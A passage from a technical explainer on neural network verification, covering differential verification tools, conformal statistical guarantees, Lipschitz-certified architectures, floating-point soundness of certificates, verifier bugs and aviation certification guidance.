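so the original also prefers k to j. The factor of 2 is necessary. If the student gives scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the original could give 0.9 to both. A user who can bound the change in the lead directly may need less, because the two scores may rise and fall together.

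The same argument covers any linear condition on the outputs. If the property requires c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ ≤ d, the user subtracts δ(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|) from d before checking the student. For a comparison of two scores, the coefficients are 1 and −1, so the amount subtracted is again 2δ.

The rule can sometimes also disprove the bound b for the original without running it. If the student's output exceeds b + δ on some input, the original's output exceeds b on that input. If the student's largest output lies between b − δ and b + δ, the rule doesn't determine whether the original's output can exceed b.

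To carry an upper limit over from S to T, we only need to know how far T can exceed S. This amount is zero when S is an abstract network built by merging neurons.

### Proving how far apart two networks can be

The simplest way to prove a value for δ is to join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both and subtracts one output from the other. An ordinary verifier can then check whether the difference stays between −δ and δ. The new property format, VNN-LIB 2.0, lets a user state this property without building a combined network. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers added support for properties that involve several networks.

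The difference between the two networks is difficult to bound precisely. Suppose a neuron in the original receives a, the matching neuron in the student receives b, and both values lie in [−1, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. A zonotope method that treats the two ReLUs separately replaces them with a/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4 and b/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. Subtracting gives (a − b)/2 ± 1/2, so the method can only bound the difference between the outputs by 0.55. The true difference is at most 0.1, because ReLU never increases the distance between two values.

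Differential verification avoids this loss by following the difference itself through both networks, layer by layer. For an affine step with weight w₁ in one network and w₂ in the other, it uses the identity

w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ = w₁(x₁ − x₂) + (w₁ − w₂)x₂.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by the current layer's weights. Suppose the original multiplies its input x by 2 and then by 3, while the student multiplies it by 1.9 and then by 2.9, with x between 0 and 1. After the first step, the difference lies in [0, 0.1]. After the second, it lies in 3 × [0, 0.1] + 0.1 × [0, 1.9], which is [0, 0.49]. This range is exact, since the networks compute 6x and 5.51x, which differ by 0.49x. Computing separate intervals for the two outputs and subtracting them would give the much wider range [−5.51, 6].

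*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a method of this kind. It pairs the neurons and connections of two networks and verifies them together. Its tests include quantized copies, whose weights use fewer bits. *NeuroDiff* (2020) improves the approximation for ReLUs and reports being up to 1,000 times as fast and five times as accurate as the best earlier tool. According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), DiffRNN extends the idea to recurrent networks, which process sequences and contain products that ReluDiff cannot handle.

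Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, combined this approach with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. For each pair of neurons, it computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. A neuron can be always active, always inactive or unstable, which gives nine combinations for a pair. In six of them, VeryDiff can compute the difference without adding a new error term. It needs one in the other three, where both neurons are unstable or one is unstable and the other is always active.

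They tested VeryDiff on pruned copies of the aircraft networks and of handwritten-digit classifiers, some of them trained further after pruning. The table counts the questions for which each tool proved that the two networks' outputs stay within a given distance of each other, and the questions for which it found an input where the outputs are further apart. NNEquiv is an earlier tool for comparing networks.

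| Tool | Aircraft, proved | Aircraft, refuted | Digits, proved | Digits, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff proved the most properties in both groups, but α,β-CROWN and NNEquiv found more counterexamples for the digit networks. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because of its attack methods. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 properties of the aircraft networks, against 121 for NeuroDiff, and 457 of the digit networks, against 410. VeryDiff refines its bounds only by splitting the input range, and its developers do not guarantee that it will reach an answer.

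### When the labels matter more than the scores

Two classifiers can give similar scores and still choose different labels. If one scores two labels 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.51, each label's scores differ by only 0.02, but the classifiers choose different labels. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between two networks' outputs did not help to prove that they always choose the same label, and even slowed the proofs down. Such a proof must cover inputs where the first network's chosen label leads by an arbitrarily small amount, and any possible difference against that label can then change the second network's choice.

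They therefore ask for agreement only where the first network is confident. Many classifiers use the softmax function to turn scores into positive confidences that add up to 1. If a label has confidence c, its score leads every other score by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). For a confidence of 90%, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the margin rule, the second network must choose the same label if each of its scores differs from the first network's by less than half that lead, or about 1.1.

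Teuber and colleagues use the trusted older network as the first network and the pruned copy as the second. A user with a proof about a retrained student would reverse the roles, proving first that the student gives the right label with at least 90% confidence throughout the region, and then that the original agrees wherever the student is that confident.

The tests used networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where decisions have to be very fast, so small pruned networks are useful. VeryDiff found proofs for 77 questions and α,β-CROWN for 18. Some of these guarantees cover very little. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where confidence was at least 99.99999%.

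### Linear models with a proven margin

The LinearizeNN benchmark proves a margin for a much simpler stand-in. Kaulen and colleagues describe its subject as a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The designers joined this network to an image generator, so the combined network takes four numbers instead of an image. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two range from −0.8 to 0.8 and represent changes in the surroundings.

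In earlier work, the designers had approximated the controller with a set of linear models, each for its own part of the input range. The benchmark checks whether

Ax + b + u₁ ≤ T(x) ≤ Ax + b + u₂

for every x in that part, where Ax + b is the linear model and u₁ and u₂ are the permitted errors below and above it. Suppose the linear model's output stays between −2 and 3, with u₁ = −0.5 and u₂ = 0.4. A successful proof then shows that the network's output stays between −2.5 and 3.4.

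In 2025, six of the seven tools reported 59 of the 60 properties as proved and refuted the remaining one. Only five of the six gave proofs, since SobolBox relies on sampling. The seventh tool, NNV, proved 40 and refuted one. The refuted property's margin was too small, and any analysis relying on that linear model would have needed a wider margin or a smaller region.

These questions are much easier with only four inputs. Splitting each input's range in half gives 16 smaller regions, whereas doing the same for a DAVE-2 image would give 2^30,000. The tools also had to analyse the original network to prove each margin, so the linear models do not help a user whose verifier cannot process that network. The models can still simplify a later analysis of how the aircraft moves.

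### The closeness proof has to cover the original's layers

If the student S always outputs zero, proving that it differs from the original network T by at most δ means proving that T(x) stays between −δ and δ. This is an ordinary property of T, so using the student saves no work.

Proving that two networks' outputs stay close is no easier in the worst case than verifying one network. Teuber and colleagues note that finding an input where two ReLU networks differ by more than a given amount is NP-complete, as is finding a counterexample for one network. They prove that finding an input where the two networks choose different labels is also NP-complete.

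Differential methods do well in practice because they exploit similar weights, but the weights of R4V's students have little similarity to the original's. VeryDiff only works if both networks have the same number of layers. It can pad a narrower layer with zeros, but R4V's drop operation removes whole layers. R4V also trains the remaining layers from scratch, so a neuron in the student may play a different role from the neuron in the same position in the original.

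A small example shows how much the pairing matters. Let both networks compute the absolute value of x on [−1, 1], but list their two hidden neurons in opposite orders:

- The original computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
- The student computes ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x).

The outputs are always equal. Pairing neurons by position, however, compares x with −x, and these differ by up to 2.

| Method | Bound on the difference between the outputs |
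|---|---|
| Separate zonotopes | Between −1 and 1 |
| VeryDiff's rule, neurons paired by position | Between −2 and 2 |
| VeryDiff's rule, matching neurons paired | Exactly 0 |

If the neurons are paired wrongly, tracking the difference between the networks works worse than ignoring it. Reordering the neurons fixes this example, but separately trained networks usually have no exact match between their neurons. Transferring weights from the original network might keep more neurons aligned, and Shriver and colleagues list this as future work. Teuber and colleagues also warn that larger weight differences can reduce the speed-up.

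Lipschitz constants offer another route that does not pair neurons. If the networks have constants L_T and L_S, and every input in the region is within distance r of the centre x₀, then

|T(x) − S(x)| ≤ |T(x₀) − S(x₀)| + (L_T + L_S)r.

The user can measure the gap at the centre by running both networks once. But r is large for images. Changing all 30,000 values of a DAVE-2 image by 2 moves it a distance of 2√30,000, or about 346. If the gap at the centre is 3 degrees and the user wants to keep the gap within 5, the two constants must add up to no more than about 0.0058 degrees per unit of distance. Proving such a small constant for the original also requires a method that handles all its layers.

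A closeness proof is still useful in some cases. One program may be able to bound the original's layers while another is better at proving the property, and a proven bound on the gap between the networks lets the user combine the two results. The user can also prove the bound once for a large region and then check many properties on the smaller network. The most natural case is a pruned copy of a network that has already been verified. The two networks have similar weights, and the existing proof carries over to the copy if its margin is large enough to cover the gap.

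### Guarantees from random samples

A statistical method avoids the circularity by running the original network instead of analysing it. It works with any layer type, but its result covers most inputs under a chosen probability distribution, not all inputs.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe such a method for networks that label every pixel of an image. It comes from earlier work by Hashemi and others, and NNV offers a version of it. The method uses a small ReLU network as a surrogate, which is a stand-in with a measured error margin:

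1. Choose a probability distribution over the input region.
2. Draw inputs from it and train the surrogate to imitate the original on them.
3. Compute a set that provably contains all the surrogate's outputs for the region.
4. Draw m new inputs from the same distribution, run both networks on each, and record a score for the size of the gap.
5. Sort the scores and enlarge the set from step 3 to allow for the ℓ-th smallest.

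The last two steps are a form of conformal inference, which uses a sample of past errors to limit a future one. The guarantee has two levels:

Pr[ Pr[T(x) lies in the enlarged set] > 1 − ε ] > 1 − B.

The inner probability is over a new input x drawn from the chosen distribution. The outer probability is over the random draw of the m inputs in step 4, since an unlucky draw can make the margin too small. B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, evaluated at 1 − ε.

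If the user takes the largest score as the margin, so that ℓ = m, then B is (1 − ε)^m. This is because the margin covers less than a share 1 − ε of the inputs only if all m scores fall outside the largest ε of possible scores, and each one does so with probability 1 − ε. The table gives the number of samples needed for 99% confidence.

| Share of inputs covered | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
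| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |
| 99.9999% | About 4.6 million |

A simpler form of conformal inference gives one combined probability for the calibration sample and the new input. With 99 scores in the calibration sample, using the 90th smallest gives 90% coverage on average over possible samples. But the chance that a particular sample gives true coverage above 90% is only slightly better than even, which is why Hashemi and colleagues use the two-level form.

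For DAVE-2, a user could choose the uniform distribution over one property's region, draw 459 images from it and run both networks on them. Suppose the largest gap between their outputs is 2.5 degrees, and a verifier proves that the student always stays within 7.5 degrees of the recorded angle. The user can then conclude, with 99% confidence, that the original stays within 10 degrees of the recorded angle on at least 99% of the images in that region. If the user draws ten such conclusions, one per property, they can be at least 90% confident that all ten are correct.

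The student adds very little to this conclusion. The user could get the same guarantee by running only the original on the 459 images and finding every angle within 10 degrees, because an original that failed on more than 1% of images would pass all 459 checks less than 1% of the time. A surrogate is more useful when the user needs a whole set of possible outputs and wants to ask several questions about it.

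Neither approach rules out rare failures, which are the ones that a robustness proof is meant to exclude. In the earlier example, the original network has a narrow peak and the student always outputs zero. If the peak were a hundred times narrower, the original would exceed 0.5 on only 0.05% of the inputs, and there would be a 79% chance that 459 random samples all miss that region. The guarantee of 99% coverage would still be correct, even though the original breaks the property. An attacker could search for the peak instead of sampling inputs at random.

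The guarantee also depends on the choice of distribution. A guarantee for uniformly random pixel changes does not apply to changes from rain, glare or a deliberate attack, because these follow other distributions.

Hashemi and colleagues also found practical limits to the trained surrogate. If it imitates the original poorly, the margin becomes so wide that the result is correct but of little use. Training gets harder as more pixels can vary, and NNV, which computes the surrogate's output set, often runs out of memory. Their new version replaces the surrogate with a "clipping block", which needs no training, at the end of the original network. It also replaces the surrogate's output set with a convex set built around sampled outputs. The method can then handle changes to the whole image, but the guarantee remains probabilistic.

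This difference matters when reading competition results. In the 2025 competition, NNV reported 71 of the 72 YOLO properties as verified, compared with 61 for α,β-CROWN. The results table does not show which of NNV's answers came from its conformal method, and the same is true of its disputed CIFAR-100 results. NNV's successor, n2v, also entered the 2026 competition with a conformal method.

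## Deploying the verified network, and the software that runs it

For R4V, Shriver and colleagues propose deploying the student network in place of the original. The developer searches for a student that is accurate enough and quick enough to verify, proves the properties, and installs that student in the vehicle. The proof then applies to the network in use and doesn't have to be carried over to the original, so the developer needs neither a closeness proof nor a margin.

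### What changes when the student is the product

Once the student network is steering the car, its error against the recorded steering angles matters much more than its error against the teacher. For the DAVE-2 students, the R4V paper reports only the error against the teacher. Assuming the paper's angles are in radians, the teacher has a root-mean-square error of 5.1 degrees against the recorded angles, and the best student differs from the teacher by 3.1 degrees. If both figures cover the same images, the best student's error against the recorded angles is between 2.0 and 8.2 degrees, so it may steer better than the teacher or much worse. For the student that lost four convolutional layers, the upper limit is 10.2 degrees. Running the students on the labelled test images would measure this error directly.

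Road trials, simulations and rare-weather checks of the original network also don't count as evidence about the verified one, because the two networks compute different functions. The developer has to repeat whichever of these tests the safety case relies on. Any later retraining changes the weights again, so the developer will need new proofs as well as new tests.

The training time is manageable. The 16 students in the DAVE-2 study took about 11 hours each, or roughly 176 hours in total, and Shriver and colleagues did not try to shorten this. They suggest giving each candidate only about 5% of the full training at first, which would cut most runs to minutes. They also recommend trying several students with several verifiers, since the best match will vary.

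Deploying the network does not extend what the verifier proved. The ten DAVE-2 properties cover only inputs close to ten of the 15,837 test images. Each property allows the steering angle to deviate by 10 degrees on either side of the recorded angle, so two almost identical images could produce angles 20 degrees apart without violating it. Neurify's developers had allowed 30 degrees on either side. The properties imply nothing about the other images, or about a whole drive, in which each steering command changes the next camera image.

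Many robustness properties only require the network to keep its current label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, that such a certificate establishes stability but not correctness, since a network can confidently give the same wrong label throughout the region. Shriver and colleagues avoided this problem by centring their properties on the recorded angle rather than the network's own output, which also let them check the same ten properties on every student.

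### A residual block that is a single convolution

R4V starts with a network designed for accuracy and then simplifies it. A developer who will deploy a new network anyway can instead choose an architecture that is easy to certify from the start.

LiResNet, the architecture by Hu and colleagues, keeps the skip connection and removes the non-linearity from inside the block. Each block computes

r(x) = x + Conv(x),

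and an activation follows after the addition. Because both terms are linear apart from a constant, the block equals one convolution with the kernel W + Δ. Here Δ has a 1 at the centre of the kernel wherever the input and output channels match, and zeros everywhere else. For a single channel with a 3-by-3 kernel, this means adding 1 to the middle weight. A middle weight of −0.5 becomes 0.5, and the other eight stay the same.

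The developer can therefore train with skip connections, which help deep networks learn, and then hand over a plain chain of convolutions that computes the same function. Merging also avoids the loose 1 + L bound, because a program can compute the merged convolution's Lipschitz constant directly.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is the largest singular value of its matrix, also called the spectral norm. Hu and colleagues estimate it with the power method, which applies the map repeatedly to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that this method approaches the norm from below, whereas a sound certificate needs an upper bound. The error may be tiny after enough steps, but a certificate based on the power method still assumes that the iteration has converged. Gram iteration approaches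 the norm from above.

To certify an image, the program multiplies the limits of all the layers before the last one to get K. For the chosen label j and every other label i, it then checks that

f_j(x) ≥ f_i(x) + ε · K · ‖w_j − w_i‖,

where w_j and w_i are the last layer's weights for the two labels and ε is the permitted change. If K = 1.5 and the weights differ by 2, a change of ε = 0.141 can shift the lead by at most 0.42, so any larger lead guarantees the label. This takes one run of the network, and Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute.

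Their results use ε = 36/255, measured as Euclidean distance over the whole image. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 81.3% | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 55.2% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 44.6% | 30.6% | 23.4% |
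| ImageNet | 1,000 | 45.6% | 35.0% | – |

Adding artificially generated training images raised certified accuracy on the first three datasets to 70.1%, 41.5% and 33.6%.

Ordinary accuracy is lower, at 45.6% of ImageNet images here compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50. The certified region is also small. A single pixel value may change by 36 of its 255 steps, but a change spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image can move each value by less than a tenth of a step. The DAVE-2 properties allow every value to move by two steps, which is a total distance of about 346 steps, compared with 36 here.

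Hu and colleagues also trained three kinds of network with the same method and the same number of channels, which isolates the effect of the block. The table gives certified accuracy, and a dash means training failed.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
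| CIFAR-10 | 18 | – | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | – | 33.6% | 38.0% |

Ordinary residual blocks trail LiResNet by about four to six and a half points throughout. Only LiResNet improves with depth, and tripling the number of blocks adds barely a point. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which starts from LiResNet, offers an explanation: the blocks' limits multiply, so any looseness compounds, and training then restricts a deep network more than necessary.

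### Other designs that limit sensitivity

A block can keep its ReLU and still have a known limit if the weights on the two sides of the ReLU match. Brau and colleagues describe one such layer, CPL, which computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

Its Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The rule 1 + L would give a bound of 3. A network built with a related layer, SLL, achieved the 65.8% in the CIFAR-10 row above with 236 million parameters, compared with LiResNet's 49 million. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their own architecture, certified accuracy fell to 59.5%, so the earlier network's size probably explains much of its success.

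The largest networks of this kind do not use convolutions. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion parameters from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and shifts, which move values to neighbouring positions. Neither operation can increase the distance between two inputs, so extra layers do not loosen the bound. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy up to 8% better than earlier Lipschitz-based networks at ε = 1, a radius about seven times the one in the LiResNet tests.

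This approach has not worked for transformers so far. Attention has no upper limit on its sensitivity, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues combined LiResNet's linear blocks with attention layers modified to limit their sensitivity, but the results were not competitive.

### Replacing some ReLUs for good

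*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes a network less non-linear while keeping its general architecture. The method selects ReLU neurons that contribute little to accuracy but make verification harder, and replaces each with a line az + b. Training then adjusts a and b to recover accuracy. Neuron pruning is the special case in which a and b are fixed at zero.

If a ReLU's input z ranges over [−1, 1], the line z/2 + 1/4 differs from ReLU(z) by at most 1/4, while a constant zero differs by up to 1. The line also needs no case split, so each unstable neuron replaced this way can halve the worst-case number of cases.

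These lines become part of the network itself, unlike the lines in a linear relaxation. A proof about the grafted network applies only if the user deploys that network, as with an R4V student.

Chen and colleagues report that grafting improved certified robustness on CIFAR-10 by over 30% without special training for provable robustness, and that it allowed complete verification of adversarially trained networks with 17 million parameters. Grafting keeps a network's skip connections and convolutions, so it can help a verifier that supports these layers but runs out of time, but not one that rejects the network because of them.

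### From real numbers to floating point

Whichever network the developer deploys, the verifier usually proves a property of a function on real numbers. A computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, so the final result can depend on the order of the operations. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 0.8 to 100 gives 101.

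A convolution is a long sum, and software libraries compute it in several ways. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five PyTorch implementations, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. The implementations' rounding errors usually already differed after the first layer. One of the five, the Winograd algorithm, is faster but less accurate than the others.

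They then found cases where this matters. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the software gave different labels to pairs of images within the permitted distance of each other, although the complete verifier MIPVerify had claimed that no such pair existed. To find these pairs, they had to adjust an image's brightness until the network was only just robust at that image. The result disproves the claimed guarantee, but it does not mean that the verifier is often wrong about ordinary images.

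Murray measured how often rounding errors make certificates false, using a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof that it is correct, but it assumes that the network also computes exactly. With 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates on all three networks tested, but only for input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the normal radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray attacked every certified test image and found no false certificates.

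But someone who wants to deceive the verifier can alter a network so that it receives false certificates. Murray changed the weights of the three networks in ways that almost cancel out in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at the normal radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, the figures were 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

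Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the function on real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns every output that the deployed software can produce. They built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another. One network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The outputs of others depended on the software library, the processor or the number of images processed at once.

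None of the eight verifiers tested was practically sound. All eight detected the easiest kind of hidden behaviour but missed the kind that depends on numerical precision and the hardest kind that depends on the order of a sum. Even DeepPoly and DeepZ, which allow for rounding, missed these. Their bounds cover the rounding errors of one way of adding up the numbers, and the deployed software may use another.

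These attacks require control over the weights, so they are a greater concern for a company that buys or downloads a network and relies on a verifier to accept it. A company that trains its own network mainly faces the small accidental errors that Murray measured.

### Which verifiers account for rounding

Rounding errors in either the verifier's calculations or the network's execution can invalidate a proof. Murray classifies tools by which of these errors they account for.

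| What the tool allows for | Tools |
|---|---|
| Rounding in the network's execution | DeepPoly, DeepZ, GPUPoly, FMIPVerify, QNNVerifier, Murray's certifier |
| Rounding in its own calculation only | PyRAT |
| Neither | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2, NNV |

The last row includes most of the tools that do well in the competition. PyRAT's developers call it floating-point sound, which is consistent with its place in the table if they mean that its bounds correctly enclose the function on real numbers.

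Allowing for rounding in the network can substantially reduce certified accuracy. The next table gives certified accuracy for fully connected networks, first assuming exact arithmetic and then allowing for 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly's input region lies inside Murray's, so it is best to compare each tool's results with and without rounding, rather than one tool with another.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
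|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 90.5% |
| Clothing images | 79.5% | 78.5% | 49.4% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 41.3% | 0.02% |

GPUPoly adds an allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances grow through the layers. Murray instead keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and subtracts a single allowance from the label's lead. This applies the margin rule to the gap between the exact network and its software. Measuring that gap in a more precise run before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 17.0% to 27.5%. Murray also modified GPUPoly to be more lenient than strict soundness allows, and this version reached 17.5% on clothing images and 3.0% on CIFAR-10.

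With 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates. A user who can run the network at that precision therefore avoids most of the problem, as long as the software performs the operations as the analysis assumes.

Murray's proofs cover fully connected layers and probably extend to convolutions. They do not yet account for the rounding error from adding the skip connection at the end of a residual block, or from batch normalisation that has not been merged into another layer. Murray expects each of these operations to add one more term to the existing bound.

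A more direct approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) evaluates eight general program verifiers on 912 tasks. No tool correctly proved more than 76 of them. CBMC found the most real violations, 305, but in the same run also reported 121 that do not exist. Another tool, PeSCo, gave between 10 and 27 false proofs, depending on which model of the mathematical library was used. General program verifiers cannot yet replace neural network verifiers, even though the code they check is closer to the deployed product.

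### Conversion and quantisation

The network file that is verified often differs from the one that runs in the product. A conversion program may merge layers, reorder operations or store the weights with fewer bits. Folding batch normalisation into a convolution is exact in real arithmetic, but on a computer the merged layer rounds differently from the two separate layers.

Quantisation, which stores weights in coarse steps, changes the function the network computes. Suppose a neuron computes 0.3x, but the deployed version can store weights only in steps of 1/8, so 0.3 becomes 0.25. At x = 10 the original neuron gives 3 and the quantised one gives 2.5, so a proof that the output there is at least 2.8 doesn't hold for the quantised neuron. The user has to verify the quantised network or prove a limit on how much its output differs from the original's. Tools such as ReluDiff and VeryDiff can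 compute such limits, but Murray notes that differential verification also assumes real arithmetic for both networks.

Quantisation can also make an exact proof easier to obtain. A sum of integers comes out the same in any order, as long as it does not exceed the largest number the hardware can hold. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks as one way to eliminate floating-point errors. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, because its rounding error has a known limit.

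Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier for ordinary floating-point software will need strong assumptions about where the network runs. If the software always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order and apply the same precision and rounding rules. They did not build such a verifier. They also suspect that finding the worst order for a sum is computationally hard.

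### When the verifier is wrong

All of this assumes that the verifier works as its developers intended. They can test this by running it on problems whose answers they already know or by comparing its results with those of other tools.

SoundnessBench, the collection of networks with planted counterexamples, belongs to the first kind. Kaulen and colleagues report that every property in the 2025 competition's version is false. Its networks contain only fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs and reshaping steps, so a tool could pass every test and still have a fault in its code for skip connections.

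Another 2025 benchmark, SAT ReLU, also includes properties that are true. Its designer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas and turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The inputs stand for the formula's variables and range from 0 to 1. One output reaches 1 when the formula holds, and the other becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample to the property therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The benchmark tests for missed proofs as well as false ones, though again only on a simple architecture.

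Elsaleh and Katz built DelBugV for the second kind of test. It starts from a question to which two verifiers give different answers. At least one of them must have reported a counterexample, and running the network on that input shows which verifier is wrong. DelBugV then shrinks the network one change at a time, for example by removing ReLUs or merging neurons, and keeps each change only if the faulty verifier still gives a wrong answer.

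They applied it to 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. The networks shrank by 96.8% on average, and one convolutional network went from 9,326 neurons to 12. In six of the 13 cases, the final network had only an input and an output layer, with no activations. In these cases the faulty tool gave a wrong answer about a purely affine function, so the bug could not have been in its treatment of ReLUs. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the tools share.

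In the 2025 competition, rounding errors were sometimes hard to tell apart from wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, the second time with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, small tolerance | Fall in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
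| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every tool, the increase in incorrect results equals the fall in accepted proofs. So the tolerance turned 433 claimed proofs into errors, because another tool's counterexample now counted. Most of them came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling. Some of the other proofs may be correct for the function on real numbers, since rounding alone could cause a violation smaller than a millionth. But the same rounding can occur in a deployed product, so a proof about real numbers doesn't rule out a violation there.

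α,β-CROWN and nnenum have zeros because no accepted counterexample contradicted their proofs on the main benchmarks, but some of those proofs could still be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues name a stronger check as a long-term goal, in which each tool would have to supply a proof that a separate program can verify. Even then, the checker has to match the software that runs the network. The certifier that Murray refuted was formally verified. The theory behind Murray's replacement for it is machine-checked, but the replacement runs as an unverified Python program.

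### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators expect applicants to justify the step from the trained network to the installed one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in the second issue (2024) of its concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside people. The paper distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which runs on the aircraft.

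Under this guidance, the applicant identifies every conversion and optimisation between the two models and verifies that none has harmed the properties established earlier. The applicant also assesses how the training computer differs from the target hardware and software, and tests the performance and robustness of the inference model itself.

If an R4V student were deployed in the product, it would count as the trained model, so it would not need to match its teacher closely. If the teacher were deployed instead, a proof about the student would establish little about the inference model. Exact rewriting fits the guidance more easily, if the applicant can show that the rewriting program produced an equivalent network.

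EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards, began work in 2019 on a joint process standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Aircraft software normally runs in a fixed build on specified hardware, so the order and precision of every operation are easier to determine than on a cloud service whose machines and libraries change.
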